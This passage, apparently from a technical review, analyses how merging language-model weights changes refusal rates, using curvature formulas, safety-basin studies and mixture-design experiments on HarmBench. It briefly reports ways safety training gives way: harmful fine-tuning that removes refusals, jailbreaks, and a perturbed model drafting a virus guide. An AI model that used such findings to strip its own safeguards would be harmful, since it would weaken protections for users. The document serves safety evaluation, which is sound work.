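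Wortsman and colleagues found some evidence that spread affects the gap. Among many pairs of image models fine-tuned from one base, those with wider angles between their task vectors tended to have a larger interpolation advantage, which is the gap in accuracy. This fits the formula, because widening the angle between two task vectors of equal length from 60 to 90 degrees doubles the squared distance between the models, which should double the gap if the curvature is the same. However, the result is only a correlation, and it concerns accuracy on images. Accuracy curved downward between these models, which made the gap positive, but refusal rates may not curve the same way.

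### Averaged weights against averaged outputs

Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a merged model should match an ensemble. Earlier work by Izmailov and colleagues had compared the outputs of the two, and this analysis goes on to compare their losses. The ensemble here averages the ingredients' logits, the raw scores that a network gives to the possible answers before converting them into probabilities. Loss means cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better. For two ingredients with shares 1 − α and α, they found

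L(merged) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½α(1 − α) × [ −L″ + β² E(Var Δf) ]

L is the average loss, and L″ is the second derivative of the merged model's loss with respect to α. Δf is the difference between the two ingredients' logits for an answer. Var is the variance of that difference over the possible answers, weighted by the merged model's probabilities, and E is the average over inputs. β rescales the logits so that the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

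The formula can be read as two comparisons with the ingredient average. The term with L″ is the gap itself, with loss as the behaviour score, and for an equal pair its coefficient is the familiar −⅛. The variance term is approximately how far the ensemble's loss falls below the average loss of its members. Because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, an ensemble that averages logits never has a higher loss than its members do on average, whereas a merged model has a lower loss than that average only if the loss curves upward between the ingredients.

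The ensemble's advantage over the merged model shrinks when the ingredients give similar logits or the merged model is very confident. A merge is therefore most likely to do worse than the ensemble on prompts where the ingredients' logits differ and the merged model is uncertain.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on fine-tuned image models, varying the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), data augmentation, random seed and each model's share in the average. When they excluded the highest learning rate, the predicted differences correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and generally had the same sign. Models trained at the highest rate had moved far from their starting point. The derivation assumes that logits change almost linearly between the ingredients, which is less likely to hold over such distances.

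Whether the ensemble or the soup scores higher can also depend on the test. In the experiment with 72 fine-tuned models, the ensemble beat the uniform soup by 1.2 points on ImageNet, but the soup led by 0.7 points on the five sets of unfamiliar pictures. Both comparisons used the same parameters, so the curvature of a score depends on the inputs as well as the models. A gap predicted for ordinary harmful requests may therefore not hold for disguised ones.

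A merge can beat the average of two models without a downward bend in the error between them, and an upward bend does not guarantee that it beats the better model. Wortsman and colleagues note that even a bowl-shaped error curve may have its lowest point at one end. For safety, curvature can therefore help predict the merge's gap from the ingredient average, but a comparison with the safest ingredient also depends on how much the ingredients' scores differ.

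### Which side of the threshold

Refusal has a source of curvature of its own. A model has to choose between refusing and complying, and near the point of indifference a small change in its parameters can alter its choice, while far from that point the same change does almost nothing. Suppose that a model's inclination to refuse a prompt is a score s, and that it refuses with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

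This is the logistic function, which maps a score of 0 to 50%, 4 to 98%, and −4 to 2%. Suppose also that s is linear in the parameters, so that an equal merge's score is exactly the average of its ingredients' scores.

If the ingredients score 4 and 0, they refuse 98% and 50% of the time, an average of 74%. The merged model scores 2 and refuses 88% of the time, a gap of +14 points. If the ingredients score −4 and 0, they refuse 2% and 50% of the time, an average of 26%, and the merged model scores −2 and refuses 12% of the time, a gap of −14 points. The ingredients are equally far apart in both cases, but the gap changes sign because the logistic curve bends downward above the threshold at zero, where it flattens towards 100%, and upward below it. The merged model therefore refuses more often than its ingredients do on average when the scores are above the threshold, and less often when they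 are below it.

The table compares these gaps with the second-order formula, for which the second derivative of the logistic function is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

| Ingredients' scores | Ingredient average | Merged model | True gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 84.2% | 88.1% | +3.9 | +4.0 |
| 4 and 0 | 74.1% | 88.1% | +14.0 | +16.0 |
| 6 and −2 | 55.8% | 88.1% | +32.2 | +64.0 |
| 0 and −4 | 25.9% | 11.9% | −14.0 | −16.0 |
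| 4 and −4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The formula is accurate for close ingredients and tolerable for the middle rows, but for scores of 6 and −2 it predicts twice the true gap. It overshoots because it assumes that the curvature at the merged model holds all the way to the ingredients, while the second ingredient is on the other side of the threshold, where the curve bends the other way. A steep edge between the ingredients would make the formula fail completely, because the derivatives at the merged model might not reflect it.

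Unequal mixing weights make the distribution of scores skewed, which the second-order formula ignores. If the ingredients that score 4 and 0 have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their weighted average refusal rate is 88.6%. The merged model scores 3.2 and refuses 96.1%, a gap of 7.5 points. Curvature and spread alone predict 4.4. The next term in the expansion, −⅙μ₃ times the third derivative, accounts for skew and adds 3.0, for a total of 7.4. This term is zero for an equal pair, because the two ingredients' scores are equally far above and below the merged model's. The second-order formula is therefore usually more reliable for an even mix than for one in which an ingredient has a small share and is far from the rest.

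In a real network the score s is not linear in the parameters, for the same reason that the toy model's refusal rate wasn't. Differentiating p twice separates the two sources of curvature:

gap ≈ −½p″ Var(s) − ½p′ tr(KΣ)

Here p′ and p″ are the first and second derivatives of the logistic function at the merged model's score, K is the Hessian of the score s, and Var(s) is the variance the ingredients' scores would have if s were linear. The first term comes from the threshold and the second from the network. Both derivatives are close to zero when the merged model is nearly certain to refuse or comply, so a gap on such a prompt must come from ingredients too far from the merged model for the approximation to hold.

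The network's contribution to the gap can cancel or outweigh the threshold's. When the ingredients' scores are 4 and 0, the merged model refuses more often than their average only if its score is above about 1.05. If the network's curvature lowers the merged model's score from 2, the ingredients' average, to 1, the model refuses 73% of the time and the gap is −1 percentage point. At a score of −1, it refuses 27% of the time and the gap is −47 points. An evaluator with access to refusal probabilities can tell the two sources apart by converting the probabilities to scores and checking whether the merged model's score is the average of its ingredients' scores.

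A test set mixes prompts from both sides of the threshold. If the ingredients mostly refuse harmful requests and mostly answer harmless ones, the threshold's term pushes the merged model to refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, which are both improvements. Disguised harmful requests that the ingredients mostly answer are below the threshold, so the same term makes the merged model less safe than the average on them. Gaps of opposite sign cancel in the overall refusal rate.

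A developer who checks a merge only by its loss on examples of refusals can also miss this gap. For the ingredients that score 0 and −4, the cross-entropy loss on the correct response, a refusal, is 0.69 and 4.02, which averages 2.36. The merged model's loss is lower, at 2.13, even though its refusal rate is 12%, against an average of 26% for the ingredients.

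## Checking that the ingredients are close enough to average

The second-order formula fails if refusal behavior changes sharply somewhere between the ingredients, and its inputs don't reveal whether this happens. Before relying on the formula, a developer needs to know how models behave when their weights lie on the straight line between one ingredient and another.

### Low loss along a straight line

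Most research on the straight line between two trained networks' parameters measures loss. The networks are linearly mode connected if the loss doesn't rise along that line (a "mode" is a solution that training has reached). *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says this commonly happens when the networks share the early part of their training or when someone has matched up their units.

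In 2020, Frankle and colleagues demonstrated the effect of shared training by partly training a network, copying it, and finishing the copies separately with different random noise. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment with image classifiers. Later splits gave lower loss between the finished copies, and even copies split early in training became connected. Fine-tuning copies of a pretrained base resembles this experiment with a very late split. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning usually changes the parameters so little that every copy stays in the base's region of low loss.

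*Entropic Confinement* also reports that the curvature of the loss rises along the line between the copies, even where the loss stays low. A merged model might therefore match its ingredients' loss but be less robust to further changes, such as more fine-tuning.

When two networks are trained separately from scratch, loss is usually high along the line between their weights, because corresponding features are in different places in each network. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured this for pairs of public language models. Between two one-billion-parameter Pythia models, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by as much as 4.60. The loss is a natural logarithm, so the worst model on the line typically gives the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models give it.

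*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes ways besides shuffling units to rearrange a transformer without changing what it computes. Researchers can also reorder its attention heads, or rotate the stream of numbers that its layers read from and write to, provided that they adjust each layer's weights to compensate. Rearranging one Pythia model to make its parameters as similar as possible to another's did not help, and left a rise in loss of 4.75 between the two. Li and Shen then trained the rearrangements of both models to lower the loss between them. This cut the rise to 0.23, which means the probability of the correct token fell by about a fifth. But the rise remained much higher for a pair of OLMo models with seven billion parameters after the same treatment.

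Matching isn't always necessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that merging separately trained networks without matching works steadily better as the networks get wider, until the merged model performs as well as the originals. But the width of finished models is already fixed, so a shared base is still the most dependable route for someone merging two of them.

### The best evidence that merging really averages

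Ingredients fine-tuned for different tasks are often not linearly mode connected in the strict sense, because their losses on any one task differ to begin with. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside such models instead. They compared features, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next one, and found that a merged model's features were close to the average of its ingredients' features. They call this cross-task linearity:

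f⁽ˡ⁾(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≈ λf⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + (1 − λ)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂)

where f⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the features at layer l. They tested it on small image classifiers, larger vision transformers and the language model T5. For each input, they measured the angle between the merged model's features and the averaged features, and then checked that the two had about the same length. The angle was close to zero, and much smaller than the angle between the two ingredients' own features. This comparison matters, because if the ingredients' features had been nearly identical, any mixture would have passed the test. *SyMerge* (2024) repeats the angle test on a vision transformer, with one task paired with seven others, and reports close agreement for mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9.

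Pretraining seems to be what makes this work. When Zhou and colleagues lengthened pretraining, the approximation improved, while the length of fine-tuning made little difference. It also improved when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but hardly changed when the two fine-tuning tasks resembled each other. They also proved that the error for any single output is at most

½λ(1 − λ) × (largest curvature) × (distance between the ingredients)²

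plus higher-order terms. This is the second-order gap formula with the worst possible direction put in place of the actual one, so it limits the size of the error but not its sign.

If cross-task linearity held exactly up to the final layer, the merged model would be the same as an ensemble that averages its ingredients' logits. Its inclination to refuse would then be the average of theirs, and its behavior could differ from their average behavior only because of the threshold between refusing and complying. But there are several reasons to doubt that cross-task linearity holds so well for large language models.

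Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work. They also discuss a 2023 result that seems to contradict theirs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced fine-tuned models with straight-line approximations taken at the pretrained base, and the replacements were less accurate than the real models. Both results can be true, since a function can be nearly straight between two fine-tuned models without following its slope at the base. But the 2023 result does mean that fine-tuning is not simply a linear process. In *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026), models trained to be linear from the outset also lost several points of accuracy on their own tasks.

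Later tests on language models found that linearity depends on the layer and on the size of the change. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) notes that conventionally fine-tuned models typically aren't linear as a whole, and looks for linearity in their parts. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares the effect of applying half of a layer's fine-tuning change with half the effect of applying all of it. In merges of the general model Qwen2.5 with its mathematical version, layers with a larger gap between the two also had larger merging errors (correlation 0.97). In the smaller of the two model sizes tested, parts of the network behaved linearly only when the changes were scaled to about three quarters of their full size or less.

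Small errors in the outputs may not be reassuring either. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that interference measured at the output does not track which merges collapse. It also cites earlier evidence that merging can disrupt how a model handles instruction formats. An average over features could easily miss that disruption.

### Why low loss does not settle safety

The loss on ordinary text is an average over many tokens, very few of which come from answers to harmful requests. A model could therefore stop refusing such requests entirely without much effect on this average.

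Some evidence suggests that safety training works in this narrow way. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) moved models' parameters along the line from their values before safety fine-tuning to their values after it. Behaviour changed on unsafe inputs but stayed essentially the same on safe ones. Moving further in the same direction, past the fine-tuned values, made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Most of this work used small transformers and an artificial language, but several related measurements on Llama models agreed with the results.

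*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "safety basin" and mapped refusals in four open chat models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B. The researchers moved each model's parameters in random directions, scaled so that a distance of 0.1 changed each layer by a tenth of its size. They took 20 steps along each axis, and at every step they gave the model the same 80 harmful prompts and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain key phrases. All four models stayed about as safe as before close to their original parameters, but further out their refusals disappeared abruptly. This basin kept its shape when the researchers used a second set of prompts and a safety classifier in place of key phrases.

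Capability changed more gradually. Peng and colleagues moved Llama 2's weights along one random direction, tested it on algebra, American history and foreign policy, and found no comparable drop. The algebra score was highest at a point away from the original model. These capability results come from only one model. In one example, at a distance of 0.25 on one side of the original, the model solved a simple sum correctly and began writing a guide to making viruses. At the same distance on the other side, it refused to help with viruses but got the sum wrong.

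The edge may be less abrupt than it looks. If 20 steps cover the range from −0.5 to 0.5, neighbouring points differ by about 5% of each layer's size. A fine-tuned model can be closer to its base than that, and over such short distances the drop could be gradual.

A more serious limitation is that merging doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine between two random directions as √(2/πn) for a model with n parameters, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion parameters. A random direction is therefore almost exactly at right angles to any direction fine-tuning takes. This means a model can stay safe under large random changes but become unsafe after a small, targeted one. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, it went from refusing nearly everything to complying with 90% of the 80 prompts.

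Another of their maps is more relevant to merging because it covers the plane containing every weighted average of three models: the original Llama 2 chat model, a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and a copy fine-tuned on those examples plus 100 safe ones. The copy trained only on harmful examples had left the basin, while the copy also trained on safe examples was still inside it.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the basin is long and narrow. They define the alignment direction as an aligned model's parameters minus those of its unaligned base. Llama 2 stayed safe when moved far along this direction, but quickly became unsafe when moved in directions produced by harmful fine-tuning. Merging a chat model with its own base would therefore be less risky than merging it with a harmfully tuned copy at the same distance. But even along the alignment direction, the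 model must eventually become unsafe, since that direction leads back to the unaligned base.

Part of their evidence is weak. They report that harmful updates have a cosine of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, against 0.0085 for random directions, and take this as a sign that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular to it. But 0.0085 is nearly 900 times what Peng and colleagues' formula gives for random directions in the whole model, so it is unclear what the comparison measures. Their better evidence is that penalising changes perpendicular to the alignment direction during fine-tuning cut the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

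Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, are more sceptical of special safety directions. In five Llama and Qwen models, they projected fine-tuning updates onto the main directions of alignment training. Keeping only the components along those directions made useful updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful than keeping the same number of random components. When they removed those components from an update trained on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, harmfulness and maths ability fell together. They conclude that the model is generally sensitive to changes in these directions, which are not specific to safety. A developer should therefore not assume that a merge is safe because an ingredient differs little from the others in a supposed safety direction.

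An ingredient can also have a narrow basin even when nothing in its training data suggests it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a score from Peng and colleagues that averages a model's safety over random changes to its parameters. After fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78.5 to 57.0 on this score, and the success rate of harmful prompts rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. When the model was fine-tuned on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, the score fell to 48.8. An ingredient's refusal rate does not show how far its parameters can move before it stops refusing. In Peng and colleagues' tests, all four original models complied with at most 2.5% of 520 prompts, but their basins differed in width and depth.

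### Behaviour that appears in stages

The clearest example of a sudden change along an actual merging line involves reasoning rather than refusal. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged two versions of Qwen3 4B. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version writes a long chain of reasoning before answering and closes it with a special marker. As the share of the Thinking model grew, the merged model's answers at first became longer, but it almost never used the marker. Between shares of 0.4 and 0.6, it switched to using the marker almost always. After that, its reasoning mostly just became longer.

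Their scores are detailed enough to calculate gaps for several behaviours. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, in marker use and accuracy on a set of hard science questions, and in scores on an instruction-following test.

| Share of Thinking model | Answers with marker | Gap, marker | Gap, science accuracy | Gap, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0% | −20 | +3 | −4 |
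| 0.4 | 4.0% | −36 | +10 | −15 |
| 0.45 | 26.6% | −18 | +10 | −22 |
| 0.5 | 66.4% | +16 | +11 | −16 |
| 0.6 | 99.7% | +40 | +10 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | +20 | +5 | +1 |

The same merged models are above their ingredients' average on one behaviour and below it on another, and the marker's gap from that average changes from −36 to +40 points when the mixing weight moves by 0.2. Checking only science accuracy would show a smooth curve. Some behaviour also fell outside the range between the two ingredients. On the instruction-following test, the ingredients averaged 1,174 and 2,091 tokens per answer, but the merged model with a share of 0.4 averaged 6,492. Wu and colleagues attribute part of its poor score on that test to instructions that limit answer length.

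The step occurred even though the ingredients were close together. The two versions were 0.027 apart by Wu and colleagues' measure of weight difference, and each was about twice as far from the pretrained base. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses linear mode connectivity to argue that mixtures of Instruct and Thinking models are well behaved and not degenerate. Even if that is true, a particular behaviour can still switch on abruptly. The position of the step also varies between models. In a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the middle stage ran from 0.5 to 0.8.

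Not every behaviour has such a step. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) fine-tuned one base model towards different kinds of text, using small low-rank updates, and studied the whole region of weighted averages between the resulting models. The text's attributes changed predictably and consistently with the mixing weights, and most pairs of attributes barely affected each other. This is good evidence that language models can be merged smoothly, but refusing is more like choosing whether to reason first than like a gradual shift in style, because the opening words of an answer often commit the model to refusing or complying. Neither study tested refusals, so this similarity is only a reason to look for a step.

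### What to check before merging

The first check is that the ingredients have the same architecture, tokenizer and base. Measuring the distances between models can help verify that they share a base. The two Qwen3 versions, for example, are much closer to each other than to the pretrained base, which suggests that they share a more recent ancestor. If so, task vectors calculated from that ancestor would describe their differences better than those calculated from the pretrained base.

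The models should also use the same chat template, the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the same system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. When Peng and colleagues moved from the Llama 2 base model to its chat version, the base model, given the chat template, often repeated the system prompt, which the key-phrase detector counted as a refusal. In a merging test, such an error would raise the ingredient average and make the merged model look worse. The system prompt alone can also have a large effect. Removing Mistral 7B's system prompt lowered an early version's basin score from 74 to 21.

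Next come the lengths of the task vectors and the angles between them. For two ingredients,

‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² = ‖τ₁‖² + ‖τ₂‖² − 2‖τ₁‖‖τ₂‖cos φ

where ‖ ‖ denotes length and φ is the angle between the task vectors. The distance affects the likely size of the gap, while very unequal lengths are a separate warning sign, since the longer task vector may dominate the merged model's refusals. It is worth calculating these figures for each layer, because a few layers can account for much of the nonlinearity. Angles need some care. Bach and colleagues warn that cosines over billions of parameters are close to zero almost regardless of what is being compared. They instead used only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training had changed most in a given part of the model, and found a modest signal in the last layer but none in the middle layers.

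It is easier to rule out a bad merge from these figures than to confirm a good one, as the step between the two close Qwen3 models shows. The most informative check is a sweep, which involves building models at regular intervals along the line, such as every tenth, and scoring each one. With more than two ingredients, the lines to sweep run from each ingredient to the planned merged model, because a line between two ingredients may not pass through it. Loss on ordinary text, refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones need separate curves, with refusals scored as probabilities where possible.

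Results for jailbreak prompts belong on a separate curve. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks written for a particular model often stopped working after a slight change to its parameters. A merged model may resist them for the same reason, but the resulting positive gap would last only until someone wrote new jailbreaks for the merged model.

If the refusal curve is straight, the ingredient average is a good forecast for similar prompts. If it bends steadily, the second-order formula should give a reasonable estimate. A simple way to tell a steady bend from a step is to estimate the second derivative at the midpoint from points at two different distances h:

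B″(½) ≈ [B(½ + h) − 2B(½) + B(½ − h)] / h²

The predicted gap for an equal mix is then −⅛B″. For science accuracy in Wu and colleagues' data, the formula predicts a gap of about +19 points at distances of both 0.3 and 0.1. The true gap is +11, so the prediction is too large but has the right sign and a plausible size. For the reasoning marker, the formula predicts +46 and +364 points at the same two distances, but the true gap is +16. A gap of +364 points is impossible for a percentage, and the disagreement between the two estimates indicates a step.

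Short distances magnify noise, so the close agreement for science accuracy is partly luck. A one-point error in the midpoint score changes the predicted gap by about 3 points when h is 0.3, but by 25 points when h is 0.1. The difference of more than 300 points for the marker is far too large for this noise to explain.

With a stepped curve, the gap depends mainly on which side of the step the merged model is on. Suppose one ingredient refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other 5%, and refusals drop sharply when the unsafe ingredient's share passes 0.4. At a share of 0.3, the merged model refuses 95%, which is 27 points above the ingredient average. At 0.5 it refuses 5%, which is 45 points below. Estimating the curvature at either point would not predict these gaps, because the curve is flat at both. The developer has to locate the step by testing more models around it, and choose a mix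 well to the safe side of it.

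## Measuring the gap with a few test merges

A sweep is practical for two ingredients, but eight ingredients form 28 pairs. Sweeping every pair in steps of one tenth would take 260 tests, counting the ingredients themselves, and would miss every mix of three or more ingredients, which is most of them. Manufacturers have a similar problem when they want to know how a blend's properties depend on its recipe. In 1958 the statistician Henry Scheffé proposed testing only the pure ingredients and the half-and-half blend of each pair, and predicting every other blend from those results.

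### Scheffé's mixture design

For T ingredients the design takes T(T+1)/2 tests, one for each ingredient and one for each equal pair. That is six tests for three ingredients and 36 for eight. Let Mᵢ be the score of ingredient i and Mᵢⱼ the score of the equal merge of i and j. The predicted score for any mixing weights is

M̂(λ) = Σ λᵢMᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼλᵢλⱼ

where the sum on the right covers every pair once. The sum on the left is the ingredient average, so the sum over pairs is the predicted gap. The formula can represent any quadratic even though it has no squared terms, because the mixing weights sum to one. That makes λᵢ² equal to λᵢ minus the products of λᵢ with all the other weights.

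At the midpoint of a pair both weights are ½, so the formula gives ½Mᵢ + ½Mⱼ + ¼βᵢⱼ. Setting this equal to the measured score Mᵢⱼ and solving for βᵢⱼ gives

βᵢⱼ = 4Mᵢⱼ − 2Mᵢ − 2Mⱼ

and the gap at the midpoint is βᵢⱼ/4. The second-order formula for the gap has the same form, with −½δᵀHδ in place of βᵢⱼ. But a developer who uses Scheffé's design doesn't need the Hessian, because the midpoint test measures the combined effect of all the curvature between the two ingredients.

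*Simplex-lattice designs*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which yarn is made from three plastics. On a test of elongation, pure polyethylene averaged 11.7, pure polystyrene 9.4 and their equal blend 15.3, which is 4.75 above the average of its ingredients. The formula gives β = 19.0 for this pair. For polystyrene and polypropylene, β is −9.6 and the equal blend is 2.4 below the average of its ingredients.

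Positive and negative β values for different pairs can cancel in a larger blend. Draper and Pukelsheim show in *Mixture models based on homogeneous polynomials* that the quadratic reduces to a plain average of the ingredients only if β is zero for every pair. A developer who finds no gap for one mix of several models therefore can't assume that other mixes of the same models will have no gap.

The gap can also grow with the number of ingredients. If the quadratic is right, an equal merge of T ingredients has a gap 2(T−1)/T times the average gap of the equal pairwise merges. For eight ingredients the factor is 1.75, so if the pairwise merges lose four points of refusal on average, a merge of all eight would lose seven.

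### Eight experts on two base models

*SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) applied Scheffé's design to language models. It used two open base models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and eight experts fine-tuned from each. Two experts specialised in following instructions, two in mathematics, two in coding, one in translation and one in safety. For each base model, one of the instruction experts, Instruction B, was the developer's official chat model.

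The researchers looked for the mixing weights with the best average score over five tests, one per specialism. The safety test was HarmBench, which scores a model by the share of 320 harmful requests it refuses, as judged by a classifier. They held back five other tests to check the chosen mixes afterwards, including WildGuardTest for safety, which has 749 harmful prompts, 337 of them adversarial. Every model received the safety prompts in the same chat format, and the experts went through the same pipeline as the merges. This suits measuring the gap, although an expert might refuse more or less often in its own format.

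The two instruction experts on Gemma make a good worked example. On HarmBench, Instruction A refused 12.2% of requests and Instruction B refused 72.5%, an average of 42.35%. Their equal merge refused 69.7%, so

βᵢⱼ = 4 × 69.7 − 2 × 12.2 − 2 × 72.5 = 109.4

and the gap is 109.4/4, or about +27 points. The merge refused almost as often as the safer of the two, even though half of its parameters came from a model that refused one request in eight. On WildGuardTest the experts refused 20.2% and 65.7%, and the merge refused 53.3%, so the gap was only about +10 points.

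On Llama, the equal merge of Instruction B with the safety expert refused 77.8% of HarmBench requests, more than either ingredient (71.6% and 54.7%). Its gap was about +15 points on HarmBench and +5 on WildGuardTest. Each of these two pairs had the highest overall score of the 28 on its base model, and HarmBench made up a fifth of that score, so their gaps are likely larger than a typical pair's.

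### The equal merge of all eight

An equal merge of all eight experts is a better guide to ordinary averaging, because nobody chose its weights by looking at scores. Jeong and colleagues report this merge as a baseline for their method but don't compare it with the average of its ingredients. The table shows that comparison, with averages and gaps calculated from their results.

| Test | Gemma: ingredient average | Gemma: equal merge | Gemma: gap | Llama: ingredient average | Llama: equal merge | Llama: gap |
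|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, HarmBench | 28.7 | 43.8 | +15.1 | 23.4 | 21.9 | −1.5 |
| Refusal, WildGuardTest (held back) | 28.8 | 38.3 | +9.5 | 24.0 | 25.5 | +1.5 |
| Following instructions | 26.7 | 29.0 | +2.3 | 21.5 | 20.3 | −1.2 |
| Mathematics | 53.4 | 68.4 | +15.0 | 52.0 | 69.4 | +17.4 |
| Coding | 46.8 | 54.8 | +8.0 | 46.8 | 53.4 | +6.6 |
| Translation | 39.6 | 54.5 | +14.9 | 42.2 | 51.6 | +9.4 |
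| All five, with HarmBench for safety | 39.0 | 50.1 | +11.1 | 37.2 | 43.3 | +6.1 |

The merged Gemma model refused clearly more often than its ingredients did on average. With 320 prompts, the standard error of its HarmBench score is about 2.8 points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was almost 10 points on the test the researchers held back. Llama's two safety gaps have opposite signs, and both are smaller than the standard error of the merged model's score. They are consistent with no gap, though proving that would take prompt-by-prompt results.

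The two sets of experts had the same eight roles, and five in each set came from the same public collection, MergeBench. But one merge was well above its ingredients' average on safety, and the other was at about the average. A developer who has measured the gap for one family of models should therefore measure it again for another.

Llama's overall gap of about zero doesn't mean that refusal is linear in the mixing weights, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. Its best pair had a gap of +15 points on HarmBench, so if the quadratic holds, the gaps of the other 27 pairs must average slightly below zero.

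The gaps in mathematics, and therefore in the overall score, are partly due to measurement error. One maths expert on each base model wrote its answers in a format that the automatic marker couldn't read, and the two scored only 5.8 (Gemma) and 7.1 (Llama). If they had matched their base models, the gap in mathematics would fall to about +7 on Gemma and +12 on Llama, and the gap over all five tests would fall to about +10 on Gemma and +5 on Llama.

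None of these merges was as safe as its safest ingredient. On each base model, two experts refused more than half of HarmBench requests and the other six refused between 3% and 35%. Gemma's equal merge refused 43.8%, while its safety expert refused 75.6%. Llama's equal merge refused 21.9%, while the official chat model refused 71.6%. Replacing the official Llama chat model with the equal merge would cut refusals by more than two thirds, even though the merge refused at close to the average rate of its ingredients.

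### How well the quadratic predicts refusals

Jeong and colleagues tested their predictions on 150 further merges for each base model, with mixing weights chosen at random from all possible values. Each of these merges contained all eight experts, while the 36 merges used to make the predictions contained at most two. The predicted overall score, averaged over the five tests, was off by an average of 1.9 points for Gemma and 1.1 for Llama. The predicted ranking of the merges was also close to the actual one, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). Results with five, six or seven experts were similar.

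Scores on the separate tests were harder to predict. The table gives the mean error in points, the interquartile range of the measured scores (the spread of the middle 50%), and the rank correlation.

| Test | Gemma: error | Gemma: range | Gemma: rank correlation | Llama: error | Llama: range | Llama: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, HarmBench | 9.2 | 47.2 | 0.94 | 4.4 | 19.9 | 0.95 |
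| Following instructions | 2.6 | 15.9 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.24 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 0.85 |
| Coding | 1.9 | 4.2 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| Translation | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.56 |

Prediction errors were largest for refusal on both base models, but refusal also varied by far the most from merge to merge. The Gemma merges were all averages of the same eight models, yet refusal rates in the middle half of them spanned 47 percentage points. With a range that wide, predictions that are off by nine points can still rank the merges well. The errors for mathematics on Gemma were smaller, but the predicted ranking was useless because the merges all scored about the same.

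The forecast is therefore good enough for choosing the safest few mixes out of a hundred, which requires only the ranking. It may be too inaccurate to show whether a merge refuses more than its ingredients do on average, because that depends on the score itself, and an error of nine points could reverse the sign of many gaps.

Noise in the 36 tests explains little of the error on Gemma. For an equal merge of eight, the prediction is 1.75 times the average score of the pairs minus 0.75 times the average score of the ingredients. If every score had an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the prediction's standard error would be only about one point. The remaining error must arise mostly because refusal doesn't follow a quadratic.

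For Gemma, the method predicted the highest overall score for a mix of 29% Instruction A, 45% Instruction B and 26% safety expert. It predicted that this mix would refuse 96.0% of HarmBench requests, but the real merge refused 84.4%, an overestimate of 11.6 points. One likely reason is that a refusal rate can't exceed 100%, while a quadratic can keep rising. The weighted average of the three ingredients is about 56%, so the predicted gap was +40 points and the true gap was +29. The predicted gap had the right sign but was about 40% too large. For Llama, the method chose 70% Instruction B and 30% safety expert. It predicted a refusal rate of 79.1%, slightly below the measured 81.2%, and the gap was about +15 points.

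The mix with the highest prediction is often one whose prediction happens to be too high, so selecting it also biases the forecast upwards. A developer should always test the chosen mix before relying on it. Jeong and colleagues tested 16 mixes close to each chosen one. On Gemma, the overall predictions for these nearby mixes were also mostly too high, mainly because safety was overpredicted.

*MAP* (2024) also fits quadratics to the scores of merged models, but the version that Jeong and colleagues ran handles the ceiling differently, using an S-shaped function to convert each quadratic into a score between 0 and 100. With 45 tests, it still chose worse mixes than their method did with 36. But it tested randomly placed merges whose weights didn't have to sum to one, so the comparison gives little evidence about the S-shaped function itself.

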